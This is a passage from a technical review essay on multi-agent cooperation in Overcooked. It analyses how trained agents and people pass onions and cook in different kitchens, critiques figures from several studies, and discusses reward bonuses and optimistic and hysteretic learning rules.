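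The count may also miss a division of labour that depends on a pot. In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook can fill the pots while the other serves. The server needs the soup to be ready, but the pot finishes the soup without any action by a cook, and in this simple form of STRIPS facts can become true only through actions. How somebody chose to describe the pot will therefore determine whether the program finds a dependence. Biswas and colleagues set out to measure only sequential and reciprocal teamwork, but this case looks sequential in the ordinary sense.

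Needless passing causes the opposite error. Suppose a cook standing beside a pot puts its onion on the counter instead, and its partner walks over, picks it up and drops it in the same pot. The handover counts as constructive because the onion ends up in a soup and doesn't loop, even though it wasted both cooks' time. To find out whether passing the onion helped, one would have to estimate how long the soup would have taken without the handover. The problem is worse if an agent earns a reward for raising the count.

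Biswas and colleagues call their measure domain-agnostic. That is true of the part that searches for matches, but the mapping that supplies the statements is specific to each game, and small choices in it can change the results. For instance, when cook 2 picks up an onion, the counter becomes empty, and cook 1 needs an empty counter to put down the next one. If the mapping treats counters as objects, every onion passed also makes cook 1 depend on cook 2, which the program will count as non-constructive because the counter is never served. Another group could leave counters out and report far fewer non-constructive interdependences from the same recording.

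## What happens when trained agents meet partners who try to cooperate?

Biswas and colleagues applied this count to agents trained with COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP, the four partner-pool methods described earlier. The agents cooked in Counter Circuit (non-RC) and Forced Coordination (RC). They had four kinds of partner:

- a scripted cook that keeps putting onions on the counter (in Counter Circuit only)
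- a copy of the same agent
- simulated partners meant to stand in for people
- people

Each cell below gives the average score, then the average number of constructive interdependences (handovers that end in a served soup). The last column gives the share of people's offers that the agent left unanswered.

| Kitchen and agent | Scripted cook | Itself | Simulated people | People | Offers from people unanswered |
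|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit: COLE | 36 / 0.60 | 120 / 10.23 | 100 / 7.52 | 76.21 / 1.89 | 70% |
| Counter Circuit: MEP | 43.33 / 0.83 | 100 / 1.05 | 140 / 1.05 | 50 / 0.92 | 82% |
| Counter Circuit: HSP | 0 / 0 | 120 / 1.82 | 160 / 4.5 | 41.11 / 1.38 | 81% |
| Counter Circuit: FCP | 0 / 0 | 60 / 0 | 100 / 6.02 | 22.55 / 0.97 | 98% |
| Forced Coordination: COLE | – | 200 / 30.43 | 200 / 35 | 56.87 / 11.37 | 38% |
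| Forced Coordination: MEP | – | 140 / 29.5 | 180 / 29.5 | 44.1 / 8.69 | 40% |
| Forced Coordination: HSP | – | 100 / 22.87 | 180 / 30 | 60.55 / 12.05 | 41% |
| Forced Coordination: FCP | – | 80 / 16 | 120 / 24 | 35.34 / 7.06 | 37% |

The last column shows the clearest result. In Counter Circuit, the agents ignored 70% to 98% of what people offered them, compared with 37% to 41% in Forced Coordination, and every agent's rate was at least 30 points higher in Counter Circuit. An agent by the pots in Forced Coordination can get onions only from its partner, so a preference for working alone can't explain why it ignores about 40% of offers. Some offers probably come too late in the round or pile up faster than the agent can use them. The same must happen in Counter Circuit, so not every ignored offer there is a refusal.

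Scores in different columns may not be comparable. Biswas and colleagues write that a team has to deliver three soups within a time limit, but in an earlier preprint they describe the rounds with people as one soup in 60 seconds. A score of 200 means ten soups, which fits neither description.

It is also unclear how closely the simulated people behave like real ones. The preprint describes them as learned models of human behaviour, taken from the partners that Wang and colleagues generated. But those partners learned from rewards for particular events in the game, and Wang and colleagues put programs that imitate recordings of people in a separate category.

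### A partner who only passes onions

The scripted cook follows one half of a strategy that Carroll and colleagues described. It puts onions on the middle counter, and its partner is supposed to pick them up, cook them and serve the soup. COLE agents did not respond to 89% of these offers, MEP agents to 76%, and HSP and FCP agents to any of them.

The successful agents relied little on their partner. MEP's 43.33 points equal about 2.2 soups a game, which take 6.5 onions. Only 0.83 handovers a game ended in a soup, so the scripted cook supplied at most one onion in eight, and the agent fetched the rest itself. For COLE, the share was one in nine.

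COLE's result is odd because its agents averaged 10.23 handovers over six soups, or 1.7 per soup, when playing with copies of themselves, but only 0.33 per soup with the scripted cook. They had learned to use the counter, so shadowing, which explains why an agent might never learn to, doesn't explain the drop. It looks more like a clash of conventions, as in the lever game. Perhaps the copies leave onions in a particular spot or at a particular moment, and the script doesn't. FCP agents had no handovers even with themselves, so the simpler explanation that they never learned to pass onions still fits them.

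Biswas and colleagues compare these counts with an upper bound, the number of handovers if both cooks followed the strategy. The bound is 4.425 for COLE, 6.59 for MEP, and 0 for HSP and FCP. These figures can't be right as described, because two cooks following a fixed strategy should produce the same nonzero number whichever agent they are compared with. The figures may instead be the number of handovers needed for the soups each team actually served. That fits MEP (6.5) and the two zeros, but not COLE, whose 1.8 soups would have needed 5.4. If so, the bound for HSP and FCP is zero only because they served nothing, and it doesn't show how much cooperation was possible.

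### Zero soups where one cook is enough

A refusal to cooperate would explain why HSP and FCP agents ignored the onions on the counter and had no handovers, but not why they made no soup and scored zero. An agent that preferred to work alone could still have fetched its own onions and cooked them.

The scripted cook may have kept the agents from cooking by getting in their way, since it spends the game beside the onions in a narrow ring. The agents may also have been waiting for something their training partners usually did, such as fetching a dish. Or they may never have seen a counter covered in onions during training.

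Biswas and colleagues don't report a solo baseline, which would help explain the zero scores. If the same agents also scored zero beside a partner who stands still in a corner, they couldn't cook alone, and ignoring the onions would be only one symptom of a more general failure. Two copies of FCP playing together served three soups a game without a single useful handover, so FCP agents can apparently cook without anyone passing them anything, at least when the partner behaves as they do.

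Earlier experiments in the same kitchen had very different results. Yu and colleagues paired their own versions of the agents with a scripted partner called Onion Everywhere, which keeps putting onions on the counters. HSP agents scored 107.5, MEP agents 88.9 and FCP agents 63.7. Mahlau and colleagues later paired their agent, Albatross, with the same script, and it scored 119.6.

So HSP and FCP agents don't always collapse when a partner fills the counters with onions. The two scripts may put onions in different places, and the two groups tested different trained agents. Yu and colleagues averaged over five training runs, whereas Biswas and colleagues don't report how much their results varied between runs. Any of these differences could affect the results, and a score of zero from one set of agents is weak evidence about the method used to train them.

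The earlier scores don't show that the agents took the onions, though. Yu and colleagues also paired their agents with models trained on recordings of people. In Counter Circuit, HSP agents scored about 107 both with those models and with Onion Everywhere. FCP agents scored about 94 with Onion Everywhere but only about 64 with the models, and MEP agents dropped from about 110 to about 89. HSP agents may have kept up their score by using the onions on the counter, or they may just be better at cooking alone.

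Another of their tests shows how an agent can do badly without refusing to help or freezing. In the kitchen where FCP agents spoil tomato soup by adding onions, they scored 15.6 with a partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, while HSP agents scored 277.9. The FCP agents were active but undid their partner's work. Counter Circuit has no tomatoes, so this mistake can't explain the zeros there, but an agent can obstruct a partner in other ways.

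### Rounds with people

Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students aged 18 to 31, 23 of whom had never played Overcooked. Five took part in a pilot, and the final sample was 31. According to the preprint, each person played a practice round with a scripted partner and then 16 rounds with different trained agents, answering a short questionnaire after each.

People and agents rarely passed each other anything useful in Counter Circuit. Teams made about 0.4 handovers per soup with MEP, 0.5 with COLE, 0.7 with HSP and 0.9 with FCP. A team that passed every onion over the counter would have made at least three per soup.

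Biswas and colleagues warn that agents can reach high scores in such a kitchen without cooperating. In their simulated games, HSP agents scored 160, or eight soups, with simulated people and only 4.5 handovers. Scores with real people weren't high, with FCP teams serving about one soup a round and HSP teams about two. Both did better in Forced Coordination, where they had to rely on their partner. Being free to work alone in Counter Circuit didn't lead to good scores with people for these two methods, so their scores didn't hide the lack of cooperation. The warning applies better to COLE, which served nearly four soups a round.

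FCP's figures also show that the number of handovers measures the pair rather than the agent. FCP agents answered only 1.6% of people's offers, yet their teams averaged almost one handover a round. If people had started every handover, they would have needed to make about 60 offers a round. More likely, the agent started most handovers by putting something down that the person then used. This is hard to reconcile with the preprint's claim that the agents seldom start handovers. People may have adapted to the agents more than the reverse.

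The best rounds look different. In Counter Circuit, the top-scoring team with each agent had these results:

| Agent | Score | Constructive interdependences |
|---|---|---|
| COLE | 120 | 3.79 |
| MEP | 80 | 1.285 |
| HSP | 80 | 3.5 |
| FCP | 60 | 3.667 |

For these teams, the preprint also reports the share of people's offers that went unanswered, which the published paper does not. The share was 12% for COLE and 33% for HSP, compared with 70% and 81% over all rounds. If these figures are right, some agents can accept onions in Counter Circuit when the partner offers them in the right way. The 12% and 33% come from rounds selected for their high scores, so they don't show how often this happens.

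People's impressions of their partners were mildly favourable. In the preprint, Biswas and colleagues report participants' agreement with statements about their partner on a scale where 3 is neutral. In Counter Circuit, the average was 3.33 for whether the partner had responded to their attempts to work together and 3.31 for whether it had tried to work with them. Both averages are significantly above neutral, but the test treats 169 ratings as independent even though the same people gave several each, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Among the 24 people who rated agents in both kitchens, agents seemed more responsive in Forced Coordination than in Counter Circuit (p = 0.035).

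Biswas and colleagues see the favourable ratings as another reason not to rely on questionnaires alone. But the ratings may also reflect help that the count misses, such as stepping aside. Biswas and colleagues also note that some participants preferred to work independently, so some of the onions counted as offers may not have been meant that way.

### How much of the correlation is arithmetic?

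Biswas and colleagues also report that the correlation between the score and the number of constructive interdependences was 0.81 in Forced Coordination and 0.19 in Counter Circuit. They conclude that the score reliably indicates cooperation in RC tasks but not in non-RC ones.

The rules of Forced Coordination guarantee most of the first correlation, since each soup there takes exactly four useful handovers:

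expected handovers = 4 × (score / 20) = score / 5

Each cell below gives the number this predicts, then the number reported.

| Agent | Itself | Simulated people | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 40 / 30.43 | 40 / 35 | 11.37 / 11.37 |
| MEP | 28 / 29.5 | 36 / 29.5 | 8.82 / 8.69 |
| HSP | 20 / 22.87 | 36 / 30 | 12.11 / 12.05 |
| FCP | 16 / 16 | 24 / 24 | 7.07 / 7.06 |

With people, the prediction is never off by more than 1.5%, so the program that counts handovers seems to have found nearly all of them. But a team that works smoothly will have the same ratio of handovers to points as one that constantly fumbles, so the correlation can't show that better cooperation led to higher scores.

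A correlation of 0.81 is surprisingly low. If a soup can involve at most four useful handovers and the average is almost exactly four, then nearly every round must have had four per soup, and the correlation should be close to 1. Biswas and colleagues discuss this correlation alongside the rounds with people but don't specify which games it covers. It may include simulated games, where the fit is worse, or the program may sometimes count too many handovers. HSP's best team with a person served six soups in Forced Coordination and was credited with 25 handovers, one more than the rules seem to allow.

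Some of the simulated games fit badly. Some counts may be too low because of the possible mix-up mentioned earlier between results for the best team and averages, but that wouldn't explain why MEP's and HSP's counts with themselves are too high. MEP also has the same counts with itself as with simulated people, 1.05 in one kitchen and 29.5 in the other, although its scores with the two partners differ by two soups in each kitchen. One set of counts was probably copied by mistake.

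The correlation in Counter Circuit is more informative because the rules there don't fix the number of handovers per soup, which can be zero or several. The value of 0.19 supports the claim that one can't infer cooperation from the score in this kitchen, but it doesn't show that the teams would have scored more by passing more. Because a typical round has only one or two handovers, chance would also keep the correlation low.

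### Differences between the two versions

Several figures changed between the preprint and the published paper, and Biswas and colleagues don't explain why. All of these concern Counter Circuit.

| Figure | Preprint | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Games with the scripted cook | 20 | 50 |
| MEP's constructive interdependences with the scripted cook | 1.834 | 0.83 |
| Interdependences started by the scripted cook, COLE | 38.5% | 58.5% |
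| The same, HSP | 28.57% | 58.57% |
| The same, FCP | 21.79% | 41.79% |
| Interdependences started by people, FCP | 48.30% | 58.30% |
| COLE's non-constructive interdependences with people | 3.29 | 6.29 |
| COLE's constructive interdependences in its best team | 8.0 | 3.79 |
| MEP's non-constructive interdependences in its best team | 76.47 | 7.47 |

In most rows, only the first digit differs between versions. Rerunning the games would usually change the other digits too, so the differences look like copying errors or corrections of them. It isn't always clear which version is right. The text of the published paper still gives 1.83 for MEP with the scripted cook, while its table has 0.83. If the higher figure is right, the partner supplied more than a quarter of MEP's onions instead of an eighth. The discrepancy also matters for COLE's best team, because eight handovers over six soups would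 be a fair amount of cooperation.

The number of games with the scripted cook is also in doubt. An average of 43.33 points would require 108⅓ soups over 50 games or 43⅓ over 20, but it would fit 13 soups in six games, or any multiple of that. COLE's 36 points fit nine soups in five games. The zeros for HSP and FCP could therefore come from only a few games.

Two statements in the published text also conflict with its tables. Biswas and colleagues write that MEP had the highest score with simulated people in Counter Circuit, at 140, but the tables show 160 for HSP. They also write that non-constructive interdependences always outnumber constructive ones in that kitchen when agents play with copies of themselves, but COLE had 10.23 constructive and 6.58 non-constructive.

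None of these problems affects the share of people's offers that went unanswered, which is the same in both versions. This makes it the study's most reliable result, although no other group seems to have repeated the measurement.

### One kitchen of each kind

The comparison between RC and non-RC tasks uses one kitchen of each kind, and the two kitchens differ in layout as well as in whether one cook can work alone. In Counter Circuit, the cooks can get in each other's way, an onion can lie on any of several counters, and either cook can take either job. In Forced Coordination, each cook is confined to one side with a fixed job and few places to put anything. That layout might make handovers easier even if one cook could do everything.

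One could separate the two explanations by changing whether a kitchen requires cooperation while leaving the rest of it alone. Two short walls across the ring in Counter Circuit would cut the onions off from the pots and leave the middle counter as it was. A gap in the counter of Forced Coordination would let either cook do the whole job. If required cooperation is what matters, agents retrained in the altered kitchens should become more responsive in Counter Circuit and less responsive in Forced Coordination.

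Results from other non-RC kitchens are mixed. In Asymmetric Advantages, Yu and colleagues paired their agents with a script that only puts onions in the pots. FCP agents scored 335, MEP agents 331 and HSP agents 377, compared with 203 to 300 when paired with the models of people. The agents probably cooperated sensibly by leaving much of the pot-filling to the script and concentrating on serving, though the script may also have been faster than the models. Cooperation in this kitchen needs no passing, so the trouble in Counter Circuit may have more to do with picking things up from counters than with non-RC tasks in general.

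The results on Coordination Ring are less encouraging. All three kinds of agent scored about 160 with the models of people, but only 109 to 124 with the script that puts onions on counters. Nobody counted the handovers, and some drop is to be expected because the script never cooks or serves.

The closest comparison using real people again comes from Yu and colleagues, who split 60 volunteers into five groups, one for each kitchen. In Counter Circuit, people and HSP agents passed onions to each other more often than people and FCP or MEP agents did. Biswas and colleagues, with different participants, also found more handovers with HSP (1.38) than with FCP (0.97) or MEP (0.92). Both research teams therefore agree that the choice of training partners affects how much passing takes place in a kitchen that doesn't require it.

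The studies differ more in which agents score best. When Wang and colleagues tested the same four methods with people in Counter Circuit, HSP came first, followed by FCP, MEP and COLE. Biswas and colleagues found that COLE came first, followed by MEP, HSP and FCP. Because COLE ranked last in one study and first in the other, either ranking may depend more on the particular agents and participants than on the training methods.

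## Could unfamiliar situations explain the failures?

An agent may leave a partner's onion on the counter because it never saw an onion there in training. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) argues that unfamiliar situations like this, more than a lack of coordination skill, cause most failures with new partners in the original Overcooked. The researchers tried the trained agents in a public demonstration by Carroll and colleagues. Even in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, the agents got stuck when a person put plates on several counters. Some stood in a corner, and others kept putting an onion down and picking it up again, although they could still have made soup.

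A neural network produces an action in every state, but training shapes its response only to states similar to those encountered in training. Self-play covers few states, because two copies of an agent that have found a good routine keep repeating it. A new partner who takes a different route, or just moves a little later, can lead the agent out of that routine. Knott and colleagues suggested in 2021 that agents fail in unusual situations because they have no incentive to explore once they have a good strategy.

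### Failing without a disagreement

Gessler and colleagues illustrate the point with the Button Game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons, numbered from 0. If she presses button a, bulb 2a lights up for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog. Bob sees only the bulb and guesses the animal. They gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. An even-numbered bulb always means a cat and an odd-numbered bulb always means a dog, so Bob can guess correctly whichever button Alice presses, and they don't need to agree on a convention beforehand.

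Ten pairs trained in self-play still failed with members of other pairs, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs his own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with everyone. In the lever game, by contrast, a player could not learn from any amount of experience with all ten levers which one a stranger will pull.

### Starting from other agents' games

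To find out which kind of failure Overcooked produces, Gessler and colleagues changed the states from which agents start their training games. Their method, state augmentation, works as follows:

1. Create ten agents from different random seeds.
2. Pair them with one another and record some games.
3. Save every tenth state from the recordings in a shared buffer.
4. Train each agent in self-play, starting each game from a random state in the buffer.
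5. Empty the buffer and repeat, for ten rounds in all.

A training game can begin with onions already on the counter or a cook halfway round the ring. Two different agents never train together, so they can't settle on a convention by practising with each other. The comparison group was ten ordinary self-play agents trained for the same number of timesteps.

| Kitchen | Ordinary, with itself | Ordinary, with others | Augmented, with itself | Augmented, with others |
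|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |

In Forced Coordination, augmentation nearly eliminated the loss from playing with an agent from outside training. Each soup takes four handovers, so agents that had never trained together made about 39 handovers a game to score 193 points. In Counter Circuit, the score with such partners more than doubled, but that doesn't show the agents learned to pass onions. Nobody counted the handovers, and two cooks could make the seven soups separately as long as neither got stuck.

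Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original Overcooked is "not suitable as a ZSC benchmark" because agents can do well in it by handling more states. They use zero-shot coordination (ZSC) in the narrow sense, where partners are trained by the same method. They accept that the old kitchens were challenging with partners who vary more in skill and strategy. Their claim that augmentation nearly closes the gap is also too strong for Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring. In these two kitchens, augmented agents still lose about a quarter of their score when they play with others, although no pair fails completely any more.

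There are other reasons for caution. All ten agents shared a buffer, so each had trained on situations that its later test partners helped to create. Pairing them with agents from a second, separate group of ten would show how much this helped. Augmentation may also make cooperation easier to discover. If a game starts with an onion on the middle counter, half the handover is already done, which weakens the shadowing that normally hides the benefit of passing. The agents' scores when paired with themselves rose in both ring-shaped kitchens, so the method did more than prepare them for unfamiliar partners.

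The size of the original problem is uncertain too. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, also measured ordinary self-play agents. In Counter Circuit, these agents scored 158 with themselves and 32 with others, roughly in line with the earlier results. In Forced Coordination, they scored 200 with themselves but only 10 with others, compared with 138 with others in the earlier study. Kang and colleagues trained their agents for 30 million timesteps instead of 10 million, which may have made them less flexible, but the two studies could differ in other ways.

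Their own method gives some support to the state-coverage account. It penalises training partners for entering certain states, which mostly makes them take different routes, and then trains the agent with these partners. In Counter Circuit, the agent scored 168 with others, compared with 38 without these partners in training. Training across many kitchens, another way to widen experience, gave a score of 52. But changing a partner's route changes both the partner's behaviour and the states the agent sees, so this result can't separate the two effects.

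Knott and colleagues tried a similar idea, with less encouraging results. They started training games from states taken from recordings of people playing together. This improved the agents' performance on tests of unusual situations, but the agents' average score with unfamiliar simulated partners stayed the same or fell.

### Kitchens where familiarity is not enough

The five original kitchens have only one recipe. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) points out that an agent there is uncertain only about where its partner will go. It therefore uses a version of Counter Circuit with tomatoes and three recipes, where an agent has to work out what its partner is cooking from the contents of the pot and the ingredients the partner fetches.

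The new benchmark that Gessler and colleagues built, Overcooked V2, makes a similar change. The game picks a recipe at random and displays it on an indicator that a cook can see only from nearby. In their experiments, cooks see just two squares in each direction and start in random positions. The benchmark has three types of kitchen, each in two versions:

- In Grounded Coordination, one cook sees the recipe and the other has to make the soup. The first can press a button that reveals the recipe, at a cost in points.
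- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no button, but the game signals when a delivery is correct. One cook might put an ingredient on the counter as a sign, and the signal would then tell both whether they had understood it in the same way.
- In Demo Cook, there is neither a button nor a signal. The cook who doesn't know the recipe has to infer it from what the other puts in the pot.

Gessler and colleagues added a 20-point penalty for serving a wrong soup because a cook with access to everything could otherwise ignore its partner and serve the two possible recipes in turn. With the penalty, that strategy scores zero on average, so the cooks need each other to score reliably.

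The table gives each agent's average score when paired with itself, then with agents from other runs. The last column has Chirra and colleagues' results with programs written by Claude Fable 5.1.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | State-augmented | Claude Fable 5.1 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 134 / 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 158 / 130 |
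| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 174 / 172 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 231 / 218 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 200 / 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 195 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 212 / 203 |

State augmentation helped a lot in the simple Demo Cook kitchen, but agents' scores with other agents stayed below zero in four of the six kitchens. A negative score is worse than doing nothing, which suggests that the agents often misread each other's signals. If one agent has learned that an onion on the middle counter means the first recipe and another has learned that it means the second, seeing more onions on counters won't help them. Other-play and FCP didn't solve these kitchens either.

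This is good evidence that state coverage isn't enough, though augmentation may have given the agents less useful experience here than in the original game. Agents in these kitchens have a memory because the right action depends on what they saw earlier, but the buffer appears to store kitchen states but not the agents' corresponding memories.

General-purpose language models wrote the programs in the last column with ordinary programming tools, so kitchens like these did not require the fundamentally new methods that Gessler and colleagues thought they would. Conventions can still cause trouble for such programs. Chirra and colleagues compared programs that the models wrote to work with unfamiliar partners to programs that they wrote only to score well with copies of themselves. Among the programs written for copies, those from stronger models scored higher with copies, but the gap between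 those scores and their scores with other partners was also larger.

Shared background knowledge may help the models choose the same natural signs, as it does for people. Memorised solutions are a less likely explanation, because GPT-6 Astra's programs did well in all six kitchens even though the model couldn't name any of them. The models' programs also worked together in two newly designed kitchens.

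### Needing a partner and needing a convention

A task can require another agent to take part without requiring the agents to agree on a convention, and vice versa. Agents need a convention if there are several good ways to work together that fail when mixed, and nothing in the task favours one of them.

| | Little need for a convention | Strong need for a convention |
|---|---|---|
| One agent can do it alone | Cramped Room | Counter Circuit |
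| Others must take part | Forced Coordination, Button Game | Lever game, Test-Time Protocol kitchens |

Forced Coordination requires both cooks, but the dividing counter largely determines who does what. The cooks can still differ over where to put an onion or when to pass a dish, but each can see what the other has done. They probably have little need for a convention, as the score of 193 between augmented agents suggests. Ordinary self-play agents can still fail badly in this layout, whether because of these details or for some other reason, since they scored 10 in the newer study.

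In Counter Circuit, one cook can do the whole job, but two cooks need a convention even if they never hand each other anything. The corridor is one square wide, so they can't get past each other and have to walk round it in the same direction. If they want to hand over onions, they also have to settle who stays by the pots.

Kang and colleagues tested a task that needs both participation and a convention. Four agents start in the middle of a small grid and have to reach four different destinations. No single agent can cover all four, and there are 24 ways to assign them. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with agents from other training runs.

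The greater need for a convention in Counter Circuit may help explain why the agents that Biswas and colleagues tested ignored far more offers there than in Forced Coordination. People also bring their own conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that its 25 participants varied considerably in how they played Overcooked. It attributes its best agent's success partly to training on several human-like conventions and partly to coping better when people departed from them.

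### An offer or clutter?

An agent may ignore an onion on a counter because it does not understand passing, or because it has never seen an onion there. HSP and FCP agents scored 0 with the scripted cook that Biswas and colleagues used, which kept putting onions on counters. Pairing agents with this cook tested both their understanding of passing and their ability to handle an unfamiliar situation, without separating the two.

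A habit of working alone can't explain the zeros, since these agents could still have made soup by themselves. Unfamiliar counters might make an agent stop cooking altogether, as happened in Cramped Room when a person put plates everywhere. The zeros therefore fit the state-coverage account better. If that account is right, the same agents should also get stuck in a kitchen full of onions without a partner, and they should cook normally at the start of a game, before the counters fill up. If the scripted cook was just in the way, they should recover when it leaves, even with the onions still there.

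MEP agents look more like cooks who had learned to work alone, since they ignored most of the onions but kept serving soup.

Full counters don't stop every agent. Yu and colleagues also tested agents in Counter Circuit with a script that puts dishes rather than onions on the counters. The agents still scored between 53 and 79, although MEP scored 36 points less than with the onions, HSP 29 less and FCP 7 less. If the agents had treated everything on a counter as irrelevant, the kind of object should have made little difference. MEP and HSP agents may have used some of the onions, but the two scripts may also have blocked the corridor in different places.

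Agents can also fail to adapt when clutter isn't the problem. *PopGen* tested agents with partners that do only half the job. When the partner filled and started the pot, self-play agents fetched dishes and served an average of 5.6 soups per game. When the partner did the serving, self-play agents did almost nothing and never put an onion in the pot. FCP and MEP agents also stuck to serving. Agents trained with *PopGen*'s own method switched jobs, adding about five onions a game when the partner served. Poor state coverage could still partly explain the failures, since an agent that has always done the serving will rarely have seen a partner waiting with a dish beside an empty pot.

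The two accounts may describe different stages of the same failure. If shadowing leads every training partner to work alone, nobody leaves onions on the counters during training. An agent later paired with a new partner who does leave them there would not have learned to take them, and would never have seen onions on the counters before.

### Stocking the counters at random

An experiment could separate the accounts by making onions on counters familiar without making them a sign of help. It would train three groups of agents in Counter Circuit with the same method:

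| Group | Counters at the start of training games | Training partners |
|---|---|---|
| A | Empty | Work alone |
| B | Onions and dishes in random places | Work alone |
| C | Empty | Some pass onions |

Each agent would then play with the scripted passer, starting with empty counters. The researchers would record the score, the handovers and the share of offers the agent accepts. They would also test each agent alone in a stocked kitchen to check that group B had learned to cope with clutter.

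If unfamiliar states fully explain the failures, group B should accept about as many onions as group C. If working alone is a separate habit, group B should keep cooking when the counters fill up but still walk past the onions to fetch its own. If all three groups score zero with the scripted passer but cook well in the stocked kitchen, the passer is probably obstructing them.

However, Group B may learn to take onions from the middle counter because they are closer to the pots than the onion supply is. It would then accept a partner's onions without having learned anything about partners. A further test could start with the counter empty and the agent beside the pots. The agent should wait for the next onion if its partner has been passing them, and fetch its own if its partner has been idle. The kitchen looks the same in both cases, so only an agent that remembers what its partner has been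 doing can get both right.

Knott and colleagues make a similar distinction in their tests. In some, the agent should do the same thing whoever its partner is, such as carrying on as normal when there are unusually many objects on the counters. In others, the right action depends on the partner, and sometimes the agent has to remember what the partner did earlier. None of the agents they trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%.

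Reversing the roles would also be useful, with the agent beside the onions and a partner at the pots. An agent can learn to take onions from stocked counters, but leaving one for a partner helps only if the partner picks it up. If group B agents readily take onions but never offer any, experience of more states will have taught them only the receiving side of a handover.

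## Can training produce agents that cooperate when they need not?

Ordinary training in a non-RC kitchen gives an agent little reason to offer onions or to take them. Researchers have tried to address this by changing the reward, the learning rule, the training partners and the kitchens.

### Paying for handovers

The most direct remedy is to reward agents for handovers as well as soups. Biswas and colleagues trained agents with the reward

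r = r_task + 0.3 × r_teaming

where r_task is the ordinary task reward and r_teaming is the number of constructive interdependences. They trained FCP, MEP and HSP agents for 5 million timesteps with this reward, and others with the ordinary one. With the bonus, constructive interdependences kept rising during training under all three methods. Without it they hardly changed. The task reward was about the same either way.

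The paper calls the experiment preliminary. It doesn't specify which kitchen was used or whether the bonus went to the partners in the pool, the final agent or both. It also reports no test of the new agents with unseen partners. The result shows that agents can learn to make more handovers in training, but not that they will complete handovers with unfamiliar partners.

The bonus is also small. A soup earns 20 points and can involve at most five useful handovers, so the bonus adds at most 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 points per soup, or 7.5%. In the constructed two-cook game, a pair earns 10 by cooperating, 8 by working separately and 4 if only one cook tries to cooperate. A 7.5% bonus would raise the 10 to 10.75. Cooperating would then earn more on average if the partner cooperated with probability above 4/10.75 = 0.37, instead of 0.40. Lowering that threshold to 0.1 would take a bonus of 30, three times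 what the pair earns by cooperating.

So if shadowing was keeping these agents from finding a much better strategy, this bonus would hardly have helped. The rise in handovers makes more sense if passing and separate work earned nearly the same reward, so that a small bonus could make passing the better choice.

Common training methods already give much larger bonuses for steps that a cook can do alone than for passing items to a partner. Yu and colleagues give 3 points for each onion put in a pot, 3 for picking up a dish and 5 for collecting the soup. These bonuses total 17 points for a three-onion soup at the start of training and shrink to zero by the end. Leaving an onion on the counter for a partner gets no bonus.

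A bonus for handovers can also reward needless ones. Suppose two cooks working separately finish a soup every 45 timesteps. In a game of 400 timesteps, they serve eight soups and score 160. Now suppose they pass every onion over the counter, and each dish twice, once empty and once full, although this saves no walking and each soup takes 48 timesteps. They still score 160 for eight soups, but also collect a bonus of 8 × 1.5 = 12. Unless the learning algorithm heavily discounts later rewards, training will favour the slower method. In a longer game, it may even favour serving one soup fewer, since 15 soups without handovers earn 300 and 14 soups with five handovers each earn 301, including the bonus.

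In the shorter game, handovers rise from 0 to 40 but the task reward doesn't change. Biswas and colleagues report the same pattern, so their result can't show whether the extra handovers were useful. Rewarding only handovers that save time would fix this, but the handover count doesn't show which ones do.

### Ignoring bad results

Another approach keeps the ordinary reward but changes how agents learn from it. One version gives each agent a separate value for every joint action. Claus and Boutilier found that this helps little, and the number of values becomes very large in big teams. Matignon and colleagues calculate that seven agents with six actions each need 42 values per state if each agent tracks only its own actions, but 6⁷, or 279,936, if they track joint actions. For two cooks, the numbers are only 12 and 36.

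Optimistic learners deal with shadowing by remembering only the best result of each action:

Q ← max(Q, r)

In the climbing game, both players get 11 if both choose a, but lose 30 if one chooses a and the other b. Suppose a player's estimate for a is 11, and then its partner chooses b. With a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary learner lowers its estimate to 11 + 0.1 × (−30 − 11) = 6.9, while an optimistic learner keeps it at 11. Once the players have tried every pair of actions, their optimistic estimates are 11 for a, 7 for b, and 5 or 6 for c, so both choose a.

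This works because a partner who is also learning will eventually stop making the mistake. But Matignon and colleagues point out that good estimates aren't enough if several outcomes tie for best. In the penalty game, actions a and c both have an optimistic value of 10, and the players are penalised if one chooses a and the other c. Optimistic learners ignore the penalty, so they need some other rule to settle on the same action.

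Optimism also fails when rewards are noisy. In a variation of the climbing game, two players who both choose b get 14 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 7. If both choose a, they always get 11. Optimistic learners count only the 14 when they rate b, so they prefer it to a and get less on average.

Two kinds of learner compromise by partly discounting bad results. Hysteretic learners use the ordinary learning rate α when a result is better than expected and a smaller rate β when it is worse. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the loss of 30 lowers the estimate for a only from 11 to 10.59. Lenient learners ignore most bad results early in training, when their partners are still choosing badly, and ignore fewer later.

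It is hard to know how many bad results to ignore. The table shows the estimates hysteretic learning produces in the noisy climbing game with a partner who chooses at random. Each estimate is the value at which upward and downward corrections balance on average.

| β/α | First player's estimates for a, b, c | Second player's estimates for a, b, c | Best-looking choices | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
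| 0 (optimistic) | 11, 14, 5 | 11, 14, 6 | b and b | 7 |
| 0.05 | 8.64, 9.28, 4.55 | 8.64, 8.80, 5.68 | b and b | 7 |
| 0.1 | 6.67, 6.13, 4.17 | 6.67, 5.33, 5.42 | a and a | 11 |
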